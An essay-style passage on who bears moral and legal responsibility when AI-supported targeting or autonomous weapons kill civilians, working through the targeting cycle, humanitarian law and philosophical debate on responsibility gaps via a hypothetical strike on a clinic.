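# Power and Responsibility in AI-Supported Military Decisions

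## What is responsibility for a military decision, and where does AI enter?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find possible targets, to rank them and, in some weapons, to attack them. When an attack kills people it should not have killed, someone usually has to answer for it, such as an officer to a superior or a government to a court. AI complicates this because software now does some of the work that people used to do, which makes it harder to tell who decided what. Lawyers and philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a harm seems to call for holding someone responsible but no one meets the conditions for it.

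Two kinds of system raise the problem. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A *decision-support system* is software that gathers data and offers assessments or recommendations, leaving the formal decision to a person.

Neither autonomous weapons nor decision support tools are new. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, has searched for, tracked and fired on incoming missiles without operator input since 1980, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that more than twenty other states have adopted it. Decision support is just as old. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed by a fixed formula. Newer tools use machine learning to extract statistical patterns from large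 bodies of data, and people often struggle to trace how an input led to an output. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that autonomous weapons have generally fired at targets such as missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and often under human supervision. It adds that the limits on where and against what armed forces may use them are loosening.

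### How a strike is decided

A planned strike comes out of a *targeting cycle*, the process of finding, checking, approving and attacking a target. National doctrines differ in the details, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, condenses them into four phases: setting the goals, identifying targets and choosing the means, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back.

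Sari, who teaches international law at Exeter, describes NATO's version in more detail. The alliance's political council first decides which sets of targets may enter the process, and the commander issues guidance. Analysts then look for candidates. They locate a building, describe it, work out what it does and judge how much it matters to the enemy. If the building meets the standard, it goes on a candidate list. Staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. The building then goes through formal validation, which tests whether it is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when troops may use force).

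The legal adviser matters most at this stage. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on attack, requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders. The power to approve stays with the commander or the commander's delegate, whom the adviser counsels. Depending on the outcome, the building goes on a target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Planners match weapons to the remaining targets, estimate the civilian harm and rank the targets. The approved targets then go to the units that will attack.

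The operator, such as a pilot, gunner or drone crew, comes last. Before firing, the operator must obtain *positive identification*, which means establishing that the object ahead is the validated target. This check catches cases where the operator is aiming at the wrong building, but it does much less to catch a building that should not have been validated, because the operator is comparing what the sensors show with the target list.

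Some targets turn up too late for this process. NATO handles these through *dynamic targeting*, in which staff apply the same criteria faster, less formally and often with less detail about the target.

A hypothetical headquarters uses software that ranks a city's buildings by how likely the enemy is to be using them. A developer at a software company trained it, and a procurement official bought it some years ago. Each morning an analyst writes a file on each of the top entries. A legal adviser reads the files, and a commander approves strikes. After one strike, a building described in its file as a command post turns out to have been a clinic. The software had ranked it highly because phones linked to enemy fighters kept appearing there, but the phones' owners were patients or visitors.

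Of these five people, only the procurement official and the developer have no place in the targeting cycle, although their choices shaped everything the analyst saw. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, divide a system's life into planning, design, development and deployment, and argue that legal requirements have to enter at each stage. In the invented case, the official worked in planning and the developer in design and development. Even a careful purchase may do little to settle how a system is used, because a tool approved for one job can later be used for another. Assaad and Dorsey cite Project Maven, an American programme that began as a tool for analysing video and that its operators later repurposed for targeting.

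### The three rules

Everyone in the cycle works under *international humanitarian law*, which governs conduct in armed conflict. According to the ICRC, any use of force must respect three of this law's principles, whether or not it involves AI.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. A clinic has additional protection, even when it treats wounded fighters. It loses that protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy outside its medical function, and only after a warning has been ignored.

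*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. Attackers must refrain if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so whether a strike was proportionate depends on what the attackers could have expected when they decided, not on how many civilians it killed.

*Precautions in attack* are duties of care. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and take feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

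Sari points out that the order in which people apply these rules matters. The proportionality rule concerns attacks on military objectives, so people have to verify first that the target is one. Suppose the commander in the invented case scrupulously weighed the likely deaths of a few neighbours against the value of a command post. The judgement was worthless because there was no command post. The verification therefore needs examining, and the standard for it is what was *feasible*. The fact that the building was a clinic does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. Much depends on whether the analyst had other sources and consulted them. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC holds that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the available information.

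### Five meanings of "responsible"

So who is responsible for the clinic? People who disagree about this are quite often answering different questions.

In one sense, being responsible for its destruction means having caused it. The commander, the crew, the analyst, the developer, the software and even the phones all did. Causing something requires neither a mind nor fault, and this is the only sense in which calling the machine responsible is uncontroversial.

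*Moral blame* is narrower. It depends on what a person knew or should have known, and on what they could have done about it. An analyst who noticed ambulances in the pictures and kept quiet is to blame. If the analyst had no pictures and no way to get any, blame seems misplaced, or at least belongs to whoever arranged the work that way.

Another sense of responsibility is the *duty of office*, which comes with a post and exists before anything has gone wrong. An army uses this sense when it makes an officer "responsible for" a sector. Assaad and Dorsey also use it when they write that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets and judging proportionality whatever technology they use. A commander can fully discharge this duty and still destroy a clinic, or neglect it for months without hurting anyone.

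*Criminal liability* has the strictest conditions. A court needs a defined crime and, in general, the *mental element* that the crime requires (intent, knowledge or recklessness). Carelessness serious enough to end a career may therefore not amount to a war crime.

*State responsibility* falls on the state, not on any of the five people. Under international law, a state must answer and make reparation for wrongful acts attributable to it, including those of its armed forces, even if no individual has first been found guilty.

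*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. Unlike causation, it requires a relationship between the two parties, so the developer may have helped to cause the deaths without owing the headquarters, let alone the victims, any account of how the ranking worked. It is also separate from blame, since a blameless commander still owes an explanation, and a culpable one may never have to give it if no one with the standing to ask does so. The duty of office tells the commander what to do beforehand, whereas accountability concerns what happens afterwards, and it fails if no one kept a record. A criminal trial is one way of calling someone to account, but an internal inquiry can also do it, and can end in a reprimand or a change of procedure where no court would convict. The state might pay compensation in full without anyone ever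 explaining how a clinic got on the list.

In its observations on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC insists that responsibility and accountability for legal determinations "cannot be transferred to a machine or computer program". This is hard to dispute as a claim about duties of office, since the law binds the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and buying software does not release them. It does not follow that someone will be blameworthy or that a court could convict, and the ICRC does not infer this. In the same passage, the ICRC acknowledges that how these systems work and how people interact with them may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce.

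### Where the two kinds of system act

The two kinds of system enter the cycle at different places. In the comparison by Blanchard and Bruun, an autonomous weapon acts only in the third phase, mission execution. Decision-support systems reach much further. Armed forces reportedly use them already in the second phase, to nominate and rank targets, and they can also serve to track targets during the mission and to assess damage after it. (For the first phase, the setting of goals, Blanchard and Bruun think meaningful AI support is still more aspiration than fact.)

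The systems also play different roles in targeting decisions. In Blanchard and Bruun's terms, autonomous weapons *execute* these decisions, while decision-support systems *facilitate* them. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has decided in general terms to attack, for example, vehicles of a certain type in a certain area during certain hours, and the weapon selects the particular vehicle. With decision support, a person chooses the particular target, using information the software has filtered and arranged. So an autonomous weapon that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier will attack the bus unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

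For an autonomous weapon, we therefore have to ask whether the person who activated it could foresee and control what it would do. For decision support, we have to ask whether the person relied on the software more than they should have. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that calling a system "support" assumes that it helps its users exercise judgement, when in some cases it appears to diminish their role.

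Autonomous weapons also raise the question of when to apply the three rules. Sari reads the ICRC as wanting the operator to finish verifying the target before launch. He thinks this cannot work when the operator has chosen only a category of target, because the duty is to verify the actual object under attack, and nobody knows at launch which object that will be. If he is right, part of the verification has to happen after launch, by the machine or by someone still watching, and the proportionality judgement has to wait for it. Sari's interpretation seems better because the rule refers to "the" target, but it is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

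Governments have moved towards a common description of these weapons. In paragraph 25 of their September 2026 report, a UN group of governmental experts characterized the lethal kind as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This description is not treaty law. States agreed in November only to spend two years developing an instrument, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

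SIPRI had judged that an earlier draft would exclude AI decision-support systems. The final wording excludes them less clearly. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari notes that earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated," which covered only components with a meaningful link to a weapon. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase, "operate together," means the same thing. Sari doubts this because sensors and analytical software can operate together with a weapon quite loosely, in combinations that change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new phrase might cover software simply because it is capable of contributing.

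The ranking software in the invented headquarters falls outside the description in paragraph 25 as long as people decide whether to bomb the buildings it ranks. If the army connected it to drones that automatically flew to the top-ranked building and attacked, the software and drones together would fit the description, even with the ranking code unchanged.

### In, on and out of the loop

A popular shorthand classifies systems by the human's role. A system with a human *in the loop* cannot attack until a person approves. A system with a human *on the loop* attacks unless a person stops it. A system with a human *out of the loop* runs with no one able to intervene.

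The shorthand is useful, but the label alone conveys very little about control. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. It has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The label therefore depends on a setting, and knowing the setting is not enough to know what the crew can see or how long they have to think.

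Requiring human approval does not guarantee much either. The ICRC cites Holland Michel's warning that a complex system can merge several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into a single output that the user can only accept or reject. Blanchard and Bruun describe the end point of this development, where an operator passively approves what the system recommends, so the decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon.

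The label can also mislead in the other direction. Sari argues that even with a fully autonomous weapon, people have done part of the selecting, because they chose the category of target. A gun that automatically fires at missiles over open water, within limits an officer set carefully, may well be under firmer human control than an air strike an officer approves after looking at a screen for twenty seconds.

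The labels also direct attention to the last step before the attack, but errors can enter much earlier. In the invented headquarters, the analyst, the legal adviser and the commander were all in the loop, but they were working from a file that existed because the software had put the clinic near the top.

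## How could it be that nobody is responsible for what a machine does?

An inquiry into the strike on the clinic would question everyone involved. The commander would point out that the legal adviser had cleared the strike. The adviser had relied on the analyst, and the analyst on the software. The official who bought the software had trusted the company's test results, and the developer had never heard of the clinic. If all of these excuses are valid, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

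Whether these excuses are good depends on two conditions that philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility. A person must have had enough *control* over the outcome and enough *knowledge* of what they were doing. A driver who has a stroke at the wheel lacks control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle lacks knowledge. Neither excuse works for people who caused their own lack of control or knowledge through some earlier fault. If the driver's doctor had told him to stop driving, he is to blame for the crash even though he was unconscious when it happened. Much of the dispute about machines is over how widely this exception applies.

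### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. He worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre and took most of his examples from civilian life. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had sufficient control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone meets these conditions. If the machine works as its manual describes, the operator does. If it has a flaw, the manufacturer does.
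3. A machine that learns changes the rules by which it acts, so at some point neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. For some of the harm such machines cause, therefore, nobody meets the conditions, and blaming someone anyway would be unjust.
5. Societies will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.
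6. So they face a responsibility gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

The manual transfers control to operators by describing how the machine will respond to what they do. When they switch the machine on, they accept responsibility for the results. Matthias notes that even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

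When a machine learns, its manual no longer reliably describes how it will behave. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find any error and fix it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules, so its makers can only try inputs and watch what comes out. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error after delivery, so errors are part of how they learn. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted that wait, because by then the lift had adjusted its own program to the building.

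Suppose the headquarters' software retrains itself every night on new phone data. The developer never saw the version that ranked the clinic, so it had neither knowledge nor control. This excuse is much weaker if the company froze the software before delivery, because the developer could have tested the finished product on a city's known hospitals and checked where they ranked. Even then, the software would remain partly opaque, and the developer might have little time to examine it. Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that engineers may replace a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing it.

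Matthias's argument is weakest on how much knowledge responsibility requires. A driver who speeds past a school does not know which child will step into the road, but that is no excuse, because the driver knew the risk. Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote, where he writes that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about the next one, so statistics do not help to settle who is responsible. But responsibility does not require a guarantee. If a commander knows that 3 in every 100 buildings at the top of the list do not belong there, he knows roughly how many wrong buildings he will bomb if nobody checks. Not knowing which buildings are wrong excuses him only if he did what he reasonably could to avoid bombing them.

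### The programmer, the commander and the machine

The philosopher Robert Sparrow took the argument to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the direction of an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine registered the surrender and attacked anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they could charge here, and argues:

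1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. An autonomous weapon could do something that would be a war crime if a person did it.
3. Its programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent.
4. The commanding officer is not responsible, if the weapon really chose its own target.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
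6. So no one is responsible, and using such weapons is unethical.

Why anyone should have to be answerable for deaths in war is a separate matter. The middle premises make the case that nobody is.

Sparrow excuses the *programmers* on both conditions, because they can neither predict nor control what a weapon does once it has learned from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. If the makers warned their customers that the weapon might hit the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever used it anyway.

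But his exception for negligence is wide. A developer who never tested the ranking software on hospitals, or who tested it and hid the results, has little in common with the parent of a grown child. Matthias makes a similar exception for a lift company that fails to disclose its product's dangers. The exception still does not cover a company that took every reasonable care, and the person who wrote the code at a careless company may have had no say in its release.

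Sparrow discusses the *commander* at greater length. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that shells may drift, and is responsible for those that do. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and he thought it applied to all the autonomous weapons of 2007. He thinks it fails for a weapon that chooses, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does but don't determine it. The officer may know that the weapon could bomb prisoners, but he lacks control over it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough will of their own to escape their commander's control but not enough understanding to be responsible for what they do.

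If Wood and Rebera are right, no actual machine belongs in this middle ground, because machines execute processes and don't decide or choose anything. This seems true of the ranking software, which had no intentions toward the clinic. If so, the commander was using a tool he understood badly, not dealing with another decision-maker, and his excuse has to rest on ignorance, as in Matthias's argument.

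A common reply is that choosing to field an unpredictable machine is itself blameworthy. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that a commander with sufficient knowledge and training can fairly be blamed for deliberately deploying an unpredictable system that goes on to kill civilians. This settles the case of the reckless commander. Someone who knows that the software mistakes clinics for command posts, and who orders strikes from its target list without checking them, cannot use the software's opacity as an excuse.

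This reply is weaker against a commander who had good reason to trust the system. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher considers a version of it aimed at the makers of civilian robots, which holds that it may be reckless to build any highly autonomous machine that might do harm. He answers that nobody treats the makers of other useful devices this way, and that doing so would be unfair if they could not reasonably have expected the machine's behaviour. He also notes that even where there is some fault, it may be far slighter than the harm. A commander who trusted the software a little too readily did something wrong, but something less serious than knowingly bombing a clinic.

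Others object that commanders already answer for people they cannot fully predict. A lieutenant who sends out a patrol does not know what each soldier will do. Johannes Himmelreich has similarly argued that being in command can itself give a commander the control that responsibility requires. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for the answer in the military chain of command, which he regards as a system for distributing responsibility.

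The comparison holds up to a point, but soldiers can answer for themselves. When a soldier murders a prisoner, the soldier is the murderer, and the officer answers for his own part, such as poor training or earlier incidents he ignored. If a machine takes the soldier's place, the officer's responsibility stays the same, but nobody bears the murderer's. An officer who trained, supervised and ordered properly bears no guilt. He may still have to answer for the strike as a duty of his office, but this is a weaker conclusion than the reply was meant to establish.

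In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. A general who did this would give the victims someone to question, and his consent would ease Sparrow's worry about punishing officers for things they could not control. But accepting responsibility would not make him guilty, just as a father who offers to serve his son's prison sentence for burglary does not become guilty of the burglary.

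In Sparrow's story, the *machine* is the only candidate with both knowledge and control, but he rules it out because it cannot be properly punished. Holding someone responsible, he argues, means regarding them as a fit target for punishment or reward, and punishment has to make its target suffer in a way that other people can take seriously. Neither docking a robot's wages nor smashing it would do this. If engineers built a machine whose suffering mattered to us, its destruction in battle would matter too, and there would be no point in sending it to spare soldiers' lives. This argument is the core of what The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots.

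People may blame machines anyway. Danaher cites an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomous it was, and less responsible if it explained what it was doing. He does not think such blame fills the gap, because explaining itself does not change how much blame a robot deserves. He also warns that companies could design robots to attract blame and so escape it themselves.

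In the clinic case, unlike Sparrow's main case, a person approved the strike. Sparrow grants that human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term, though he expects faster combat and vulnerable radio links to lead armed forces to move away from it. He also finds a version of the problem when people make the final decision. For example, a fighter pilot's computer may turn radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and a pilot who shoots down a "foe" relies on the computer's classification. The pilot has control, because nothing happens unless he fires, but he lacks knowledge. The commander at the headquarters was in the same position.

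A lack of knowledge is often easier to fix than a lack of control. Wood and Rebera describe security staff whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. The staff check the video, see no weapon, and nothing further happens. The commander could likewise have asked for photographs of the building, so his ignorance excuses him only to the extent that he had a good reason not to ask.

### Four gaps, and a fifth

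So far "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this is too narrow, and distinguish four responsibility gaps. They use the term *culpability gap* for the one that Matthias and Sparrow describe, in which harm occurs and everyone has a legitimate excuse.

A *moral accountability gap* opens when people can no longer explain to one another why they acted as they did. One example is a doctor who uses AI to make a diagnosis and cannot give the patient the reasons for it. Similarly, if the families of the dead ask the analyst why the clinic was on the list, the analyst can tell them that the software ranked it fourth, but that is no reason to believe it was a command post. This can happen without anyone being guilty of anything, and the analyst may find it as troubling as the families do.

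A *public accountability gap* arises when officials cannot explain themselves to a body such as a parliament. Its causes are as much organisational as technical. Automation moves discretion from the officials who handle cases towards the people who write the software and prepare the data. These people often work for private companies that do not answer to voters and may refuse to disclose how their systems work. In the invented case, a parliamentary committee might never find out who at the company chose to train the software on phone records and leave out ambulance movements.

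The *active responsibility gap* exists before any harm occurs. People who design or use a system may not see that preventing harm is part of their job, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know that they must use a new AI weapon lawfully, but can't because they have had too little training or are under too much pressure from their superiors. Neither the developer at the software company, who may have thought of the work as raising an accuracy score, nor the procurement official, who compared prices, thought to count the hospitals among the hundred highest-ranked buildings.

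No single fix closes all four gaps. Software that explained its rankings would help the analyst answer the families, but an explanation given after the strike can't prevent it. A commander can still be fully to blame for relying on software that nobody understands, provided he knew that nobody understood it.

Danaher adds a *retribution gap*, which arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment. As robots take over more activities, they will cause more of the harm, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers, even if neither deserves it. Danaher draws on experiments by Carlsmith and Darley suggesting that people punish according to what they think an offender deserves, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. Compensation is a simpler problem, since a legislature can require payment without proof of fault or set up an insurance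 fund. Danaher was not writing about war and does not object to robots as such, but the families of those killed in the clinic could well want someone punished too. They might refuse compensation and demand to know who was responsible.

An army under this kind of pressure may blame the wrong person. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that without explicit roles, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. At the headquarters, this would be the analyst. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges Danaher's argument by trying to discredit the intuitions behind the wish for retribution. Even if philosophers accepted this, the families might not, and the danger of scapegoating would then remain.

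### Many hands

Organisations had trouble assigning blame long before they had learning machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace the *problem of many hands* to work that Dennis Thompson published in 1980. The problem arises when a large organisation does something terrible but nobody in it contributed enough to deserve the blame for the whole. Unlike in Matthias's cases, where everyone behaved well, several people here behaved slightly badly.

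Suppose the developer skipped one test and the procurement official accepted an accuracy figure without checking it. The analyst was short of time and did not open the photographs. The adviser read the file quickly because the analyst was usually reliable, and the commander read it quickly because the adviser had signed it.

A simple calculation shows why it is hard to divide the blame. If the analyst, the adviser and the commander each miss one bad file in five when they are careful, and their misses are independent, a bad file gets past all three 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If each of them relaxes because the others are checking too, and misses one in two, the figure rises to 12.5%. If only one of them had relaxed, it would have risen to 2%, so each can claim to have added just 1.2 percentage points. Those three shares add up to 3.6 points, but the actual increase was 11.7, so most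 of the added danger seems to belong to nobody.

An inquiry could instead count how much each person's carelessness added to the risk once the other two had already relaxed. Each then raised the figure from 5% to 12.5%, or by 7.5 points. Three such shares total 22.5 points, almost double the actual increase. The shares of blame add up to too little under the first method and too much under the second, although the facts are the same.

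AI increases the number of people and organizations that contribute to an outcome. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of a self-driving car, they include the driver, the carmaker, two software firms, the other drivers whose data trained the system and several public agencies. AI also obscures how their contributions are connected. If the software ranked the clinic highly because of a faulty batch of phone records, the inquiry may never establish who supplied those records.

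### Is anything missing?

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, deny that there is a gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument and maintains that fully autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. One argument against the gap is that if someone did wrong, there is a person to blame, and usually several, while if nobody did wrong, nobody is escaping blame they deserve.

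This argument is hard to fault on deserved blame. Danaher himself concedes that a strict retributivist, who cares only that the guilty get what they deserve, has no reason to worry about harm without a culprit. But the dilemma does not solve the problem of accountability, because the analyst still cannot explain why the clinic was on the list. Several slightly guilty people, who can each truthfully point to the others, are also a poor substitute for one person who answers for the strike.

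Simpson and Müller accept that AI creates some culpability gaps but argue that these are neither new nor troubling. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account of their view, bridges also sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and people tolerate this as long as engineers have made the risk as low as technology allows, both for each person and in total. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what it should prove, because engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, and the dispute is about whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI. They also distrust letting experts decide how much risk is acceptable, and note that courts judging medical negligence have become less willing to defer to doctors' opinions of one another. The comparison with bridges is even weaker in war, because people who cross a bridge get something in return for the risk,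 whereas the patients in the clinic got nothing from the enemy's targeting software.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think the real problem is that the machine is less well controlled than it ought to be, and that searching for someone to blame distracts from this. This is probably the more useful way for an engineer or a general to think when planning ahead. But it does not remove responsibility, because control can be inadequate only if someone ought to have provided more of it, and the families will ask who that was.

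*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), from the US Naval Academy's centre for ethical leadership, suggests that institutions should assign responsibility by fair rules instead of trying to discover it after the event. No commander can follow a drone's split-second judgements as it clears a room, so it is unreasonable to hold one person fully responsible. To find fair rules, people should ask what they would choose if they did not know whether they would be the lieutenant, the company executive or the minister. They would probably spread the consequences widely. The company might have to compensate victims, the commander might lose a promotion, and others might go to prison. The article's author, who teaches military ethics, has seen war-game simulations used by defence consultants that contained no civilians. The consultants' work influences which weapons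 armed forces buy, yet they are rarely considered when people ask who is responsible.

This is the most practical of the replies. It could close the accountability gaps if the rules specified, before the strike, who must explain what. It could not close the culpability gap, because a rule can settle who pays or resigns but not whether they did wrong. If a careful commander loses a promotion under a fair rule, that loss is a burden of holding the office. Calling it blame would bring back the injustice that Matthias wanted to avoid.

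### What is left of the gap

In many cases where nobody seems responsible for what a machine did, someone was reckless or negligent, or failed to ask an obvious question. Two kinds of harm are harder to explain this way.

One case is harm that nobody could have foreseen, even though everyone took due care. It resembles an ordinary accident, like one Matthias describes. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Why not treat the clinic the same way?

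If the software had passed thorough tests, the photographs showed nothing unusual and no other source was available, the commander is probably no guiltier than a gunner whose shell had an undetectable flaw. But unlike a stray shell, the bomb that destroyed the clinic hit the building the crew was aiming at, which people had chosen because of a ranking. The families can therefore reasonably ask why their clinic was chosen. A human analyst who had honestly believed a lying informant could answer them, but perhaps nobody can if the choice came from opaque software.

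Responsibility is also easier to assign for repeated errors than for a single accident. Sparrow accepts that accidents in war will sometimes leave no one to blame, and objects only to weapons that *typically* do. Even if no one can foresee each error by a learning system, an army may be able to foresee how often errors will happen. If it knows that its software will put a few wrong buildings on the list every month, whoever decided to accept that number can be held responsible for it. And once the software has wrongly listed one clinic, the developer and the commander have learned something about phones and clinics, so ignorance should not excuse them a second time, though it will if nobody investigates the first error.

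The other sort of harm comes from many small faults and is probably more common. A disaster is blameless only if everyone from the developer to the commander did their work properly, which is unlikely in a busy headquarters. An inquiry is more likely to find that several people each did their job a little worse than they should have, and that none of them deserves much more than a reprimand.

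## Why should whoever holds the power to kill also answer for it?

The families of those killed in the clinic will think a few reprimands are far too little, even if nobody at the headquarters deserves worse.

People who object to such an outcome usually have a two-part principle in mind. *No power without responsibility* rules out impunity, so anyone who can have people killed must answer for how they use that power. *No responsibility without power* rules out scapegoating by protecting people from blame for what they could not influence.

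Armies can break either rule without machines, but delegating to a machine makes both easier to break. A general who sends out an autonomous weapon, then says the weapon chose the target, has kept the power but avoided the responsibility. If the army instead court-martials the analyst, who had two minutes per file and no say in buying the software, it punishes someone with hardly any power (Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*). Both can happen after the same strike, and the second can help hide the first, because convicting the analyst makes it look as though someone has answered for the strike on the clinic.

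Sparrow's paper on killer robots argues that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the commanding officer. The army wrongs those people if nobody answers for what the weapon does, but it wrongs the officer if it holds them responsible for a weapon they could not control.

The conflict is milder if "responsibility" means something different in each rule. The families can demand accountability from a powerful person without first proving a fault. That means an explanation and whatever consequences go with the office. The powerless need protection mostly from blame and punishment. Champagne and Tonkens imagine a general who volunteers to answer for whatever the machines do, and their example relies on this difference. But if he had no say over the machines, he could tell the families little more than that he had volunteered.

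Some people in debates about AI apply the rule against impunity to machines by quoting a line that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Digital Trends, a technology site, quoted it in an article about a Russian attack drone and credited it to a 1979 IBM training manual, but the article cites no document, so the attribution remains unconfirmed. The line's conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision has to be answerable for it, and that claim needs defending.

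### What armies owe the dead

Sparrow argues that someone must answer for killing in war mainly out of respect for the people killed. He thinks an army owes its enemies, at a minimum, a person who accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, or who at least could. An army that fails to provide this treats them "like vermin". In his view, the relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were.

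He takes the underlying idea from Thomas Nagel, who held in his 1972 essay *War and Massacre* that whatever one person intentionally does to another, even in war, should "manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". Nagel used this mainly to work out whom soldiers may attack, and Sparrow also applies it to the means of attack. A soldier who buries a landmine decides nothing about the farmer who later steps on it, so it is an accident that this farmer died and not his neighbour. Sparrow thinks that using such a weapon implies that this does not matter. He also cites Michael Walzer, who holds in *Just and Unjust Wars* that there can be no justice in war without people who are answerable. In the later *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity because, in an important sense, nobody decides whether the person under attack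 should live or die.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reply that convention largely determines what counts as disrespect. Nagel himself observed that culture makes a punch in the mouth an insult as well as an injury. They think only someone nostalgic for medieval chivalry still finds artillery a disrespectful way to kill. They expect people to get used to killer robots, as shoppers got used to self-checkout tills.

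They may be right about the insult, but the relatives' claim does not depend on it, because even a family entirely used to robots will still want to know why one attacked the clinic.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, starts from this claim to an answer in her essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, September 2026). She traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. To be responsible is to answer to someone, and everyone affected by the use of force is owed that answer as a person, not a data point. The etymology proves nothing by itself, but it helps to explain her complaint about work on "responsible AI". Most of it, she writes, is about how to make a system comply with the law, and not everything lawful is ethical. The headquarters might be able to show that it took every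 feasible precaution before the strike and still be unable to tell the families why the clinic was on the list. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, had already warned that the loss of ethical thinking in war may foreshadow its loss in public life more broadly.

The argument from respect applies differently to the two kinds of system. With an autonomous weapon, perhaps nobody decided about the target, whereas the commander at the headquarters looked at a file on one particular building and ordered its destruction. He can't be accused of leaving the decision to chance, though he may still have no good reason to give the families.

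### Deterrence and learning from error

Sparrow also argues from consequences. If nobody can identify who is responsible for war crimes, nobody can be prosecuted for them, and he expects this to have disastrous effects on how armies fight. This is plausible, but it supports a weaker demand than the argument from respect does, because courts can deter crimes without holding someone responsible for every death, as long as they convict enough of the people who commit them.

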